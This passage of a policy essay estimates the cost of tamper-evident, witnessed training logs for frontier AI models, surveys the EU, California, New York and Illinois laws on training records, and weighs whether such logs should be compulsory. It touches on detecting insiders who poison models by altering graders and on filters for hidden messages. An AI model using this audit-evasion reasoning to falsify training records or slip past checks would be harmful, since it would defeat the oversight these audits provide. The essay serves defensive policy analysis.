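The cost of engineering is harder to estimate because the work is in connecting the log to other systems, including the data loader, the graders, the archive and the approval system. Four engineers for a year, at $750,000 each, would cost $3 million.

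METR's work at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or just over half a person-year. At $500,000 per person per year, the auditors' time would cost about $260,000. A permanent team costs far more. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, including risk assessment.

The last item is computation for checking the run. Choi and colleagues' memorisation tests cost about 1.3% of the original training. Those tests don't suit reinforcement learning, but the same share is a reasonable budget for re-running segments:

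1.3% × $100 million = $1.3 million

The audit budget covers re-running 13 of the 1,000 segments. That is plenty to expose an insider who falsified the last 400, but it would probably miss one who falsified a single segment. Re-running one suspected segment costs $100,000.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | 1,000 snapshots, with training stopped for each | $580,000 |
| Snapshot storage | 14 petabytes in a slow archive for five years | $840,000 |
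| Log service | $500 a month for five years | $30,000 |
| Witnesses and timestamps | Seven paid witnesses for a year, and a token for every step | $70,000 |
| Engineering | Four people for a year | $3 million |
| Auditor staff | 2.5 people for eleven weeks | $260,000 |
| Re-run compute | 1.3% of the run | $1.3 million |
| **Total** | | **About $6.1 million** |
| Optional: repeatable training on the same machines | 12% to 38% more training time | $12 million to $38 million |
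| Optional: exact repetition on any hardware | Five times the training time | $400 million |

Engineering makes up half of the $6.1 million, and much of it is a one-off cost, so the same work on a second run might cost about $3 million. Re-running and the snapshots account for most of the rest. The log, witnesses and timestamps, which make later rewriting detectable, together cost about $100,000, or 0.1% of the cost of the run. Nearly all the money goes on connecting the log to the training system and checking whether the record is true.

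Exact repetition would add far more overhead than everything else combined. The range for repeatable training on the same machines is based on the assumption that attention takes up a fifth of the run and text generation half. A 37.9% loss of throughput in attention would add about 12% to the training time, and a 34% loss in generation would add another 26%. A developer that accepts small numerical differences between runs can avoid this overhead.

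The estimate leaves out the cost of a facility that both sides trust, because such facilities have no market price yet. If the auditor had to build one for a single developer, it could easily become the largest expense.

### Costs that are not money

Training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and an auditor who can read the graders can see many of those methods. Auditors may also be easier to steal from than the developer. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, someone systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either incident.

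METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved have information about an unreleased model, and they discuss it using codenames. These precautions lower the risk of a leak but leave fewer colleagues able to check the researchers' conclusions.

A more promising approach is to conduct audits without exchanging secrets. At the AViD workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, which builds privacy software, discussed audits that don't require the developer to share its model or the auditor to share its private tests. The workshop's summary also raises the possibility that an AI model could read confidential records and report only overall results. That would suit a search through 82 million rollouts if both sides trusted the model.

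Slower research may cost a developer more than anything in the table. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of the security measures they recommend impose "significant productivity taxes" and that this friction keeps companies from adopting them. The example cluster costs about $3.6 million a day. If a new grader needed two signatures and one signer was unreachable for a day, leaving the machines idle would cost more than the year of engineering. The approval rule should let the run continue with the old grader until the new one is approved, and a second signer should always be on call.

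Banerjee and Aarne also point out that keeping teams apart may make the filters worse. If one group builds the spam filter and another looks for hidden messages, no single insider learns the whole system, but fewer people understand how the filters fit together.

Opening the log can also expose personal data. Rollouts and training files may include names, medical details and private conversations, and each auditor who reads them adds to the number of people with access. Proofs for selected entries expose much less. Auditors who read the records on site can start with the code, graders and approvals, and open personal material only if their findings give them reason to.

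A copyright owner suing an AI developer would want a complete record of its training files, and a log with outside witnesses makes it hard for the developer to claim that no such record existed. Lawyers may therefore advise developers to keep fewer records. The same record could help an honest company defend itself, since it can show which version of a dataset the company used and when. But the expected legal cost gives even honest companies a reason not to open their logs voluntarily.

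### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs for at least six months. These logs describe a system in use, so they would show what a hiring program did with an application, for example, but not whose grades were used to train the model behind it.

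For general-purpose models, Article 53 and Annex XI require technical documentation that covers the training process and where the data came from. Neither provision stops a company from compiling the document after the run or revising it without leaving a trace.

The Act's inspection powers are stronger. Under Articles 91 and 92, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an interface or to the source code. It can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. An inspector who suspected that a company had edited its training record would still need a way to prove it, and the Act doesn't require the company to keep a log that would reveal the edit.

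California's SB 53 deals more directly with insiders. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Changing a grader to change the weights arguably counts as unauthorised modification, but the developer decides what protection to use.

SB 53 also allows companies to redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. They have to describe and justify the redactions as far as they can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A salted hash in the published version would let a regulator confirm years later that the company had kept the same text, but the law doesn't require one.

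New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A company that discovers a poisoned model may therefore have three days to tell the state what it knows. A reliable training record would help it report accurately, but the company decides whether to keep one.

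Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Those auditors will have to rely on the developer's records. If the records are ordinary files, an auditor has no independent way to tell whether someone altered them before the audit.

None of the four laws appears to require a tamper-evident record of training. US securities brokers face a stricter duty, since they must be able to produce the original version of a record that someone later changed.

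### Should such logs be compulsory?

The best argument for requiring outside witnesses is that a dishonest developer won't volunteer for them. An honest developer has good reason to adopt a log anyway, to protect itself from its own staff, but only a rule will put outside witnesses on the log of a company that doesn't want them. That rule has to be in force before the training run starts.

Competition is another reason for a common rule. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will fund the necessary research and engineering. A company that spends months connecting a log to its training system falls behind rivals that don't, whereas a common rule would slow them all.

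Supporters can also argue that verification would help the industry. *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), argues that developers could prove a model was trained with particular data safeguards without exposing sensitive information. Customers with little reason to trust a developer might then adopt its models sooner. This supports building the technology, but if the commercial benefits are as large as IFP hopes, companies may not need to be forced to use it.

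Any rule would also need penalties, and those depend on the odds of detection. The online essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* draws on a standard idea from cryptography about cheats who have to stay hidden. Such a cheat is deterred when

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *C* is the cost of getting caught and *G* is the expected gain. The essay argues that random checks work well against such cheats, because one failure exposes them.

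In the example run, the penalty needed to deter cheating depends heavily on *p*. Suppose a cover-up is worth $50 million to a dishonest developer. If the developer falsified 400 segments and an auditor re-ran 13, detection would be almost certain, and a penalty slightly above $50 million would be enough. If the developer falsified one segment, the same audit would have a 1.3% chance of finding it, and the penalty would have to exceed $3.8 billion. A $1 million fine would be too small in either case. Losing customers might deter the developer, but only if the public learned of the failed check, which is another reason to let auditors publish the results.

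Opponents of a legal mandate have a strong argument about timing. The AViD summary says that many of the approaches it discusses are not yet ready to deploy at scale, and it lists assurance of training as a direction for future research. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of the methods they surveyed would need years of development. A law that required exact repetition of training runs now would multiply training costs, and one that named a particular technology could lock companies into a poor design.

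The workshop's summary is neutral on compulsory logs, but both sides can use its account of the obstacles. Participants thought nobody would adopt verification without strong guarantees of confidentiality, especially across borders. According to the summary, outside evaluators also often have few resources and limited visibility into how developers build their models. Making logs compulsory could fix the limited visibility, but it would worsen the shortage of resources, at least at first, because every large developer would need auditors at once.

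Much of the workshop focused on proving which model is running after release, something companies have commercial reasons to do voluntarily. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that recomputes a model's outputs despite the usual rounding differences, and Anjay Friedman of RAND discussed how to log inputs and outputs securely so that someone can later recompute a sample. Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype that ties outputs to a particular set of weights. This work may make training logs cheaper, since they need many of the same tools. The workshop's announcement, *Verification Workshop*, had called for research on letting auditors verify claims about training without exposing the weights.

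Another objection is that companies could keep a compulsory log merely to satisfy the rule, as many brokers did with write-once storage. An AI company could have a properly witnessed log that its own engineers never look at and whose entries nobody outside can open. Such a log would still preserve evidence for a later investigation, but the public might take it as a sign that nothing was wrong with the model.

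The burden would also be heavier for small developers, because the engineering costs about the same whatever the size of the run. A $3 million expense is 3% of a $100 million run but more than the cost of a $2 million one. Any duty should have a high threshold, as the American state laws already do.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend voluntary security frameworks from NIST. These would let companies find out which designs work, and they are a sensible response to lone insiders, whom developers already want to catch. They offer little protection against a dishonest developer, who can ignore them or claim to follow them without doing so.

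Given these estimated costs, one compromise would be a law requiring large developers to send checkpoints to outside witnesses during every major run and to keep the underlying records for a fixed period. In the example, witnessing would add well under 1% to the cost of the run and reveal almost nothing about the company's methods. The law would need to specify how often developers save snapshots, because saving one at every step could cost more than the rest of the system. Regulators could inspect the underlying records after a serious incident or during an audit like those Illinois will require. Re-runs could stay voluntary until auditors have a safe place to do them, as long as developers keep the snapshots needed.
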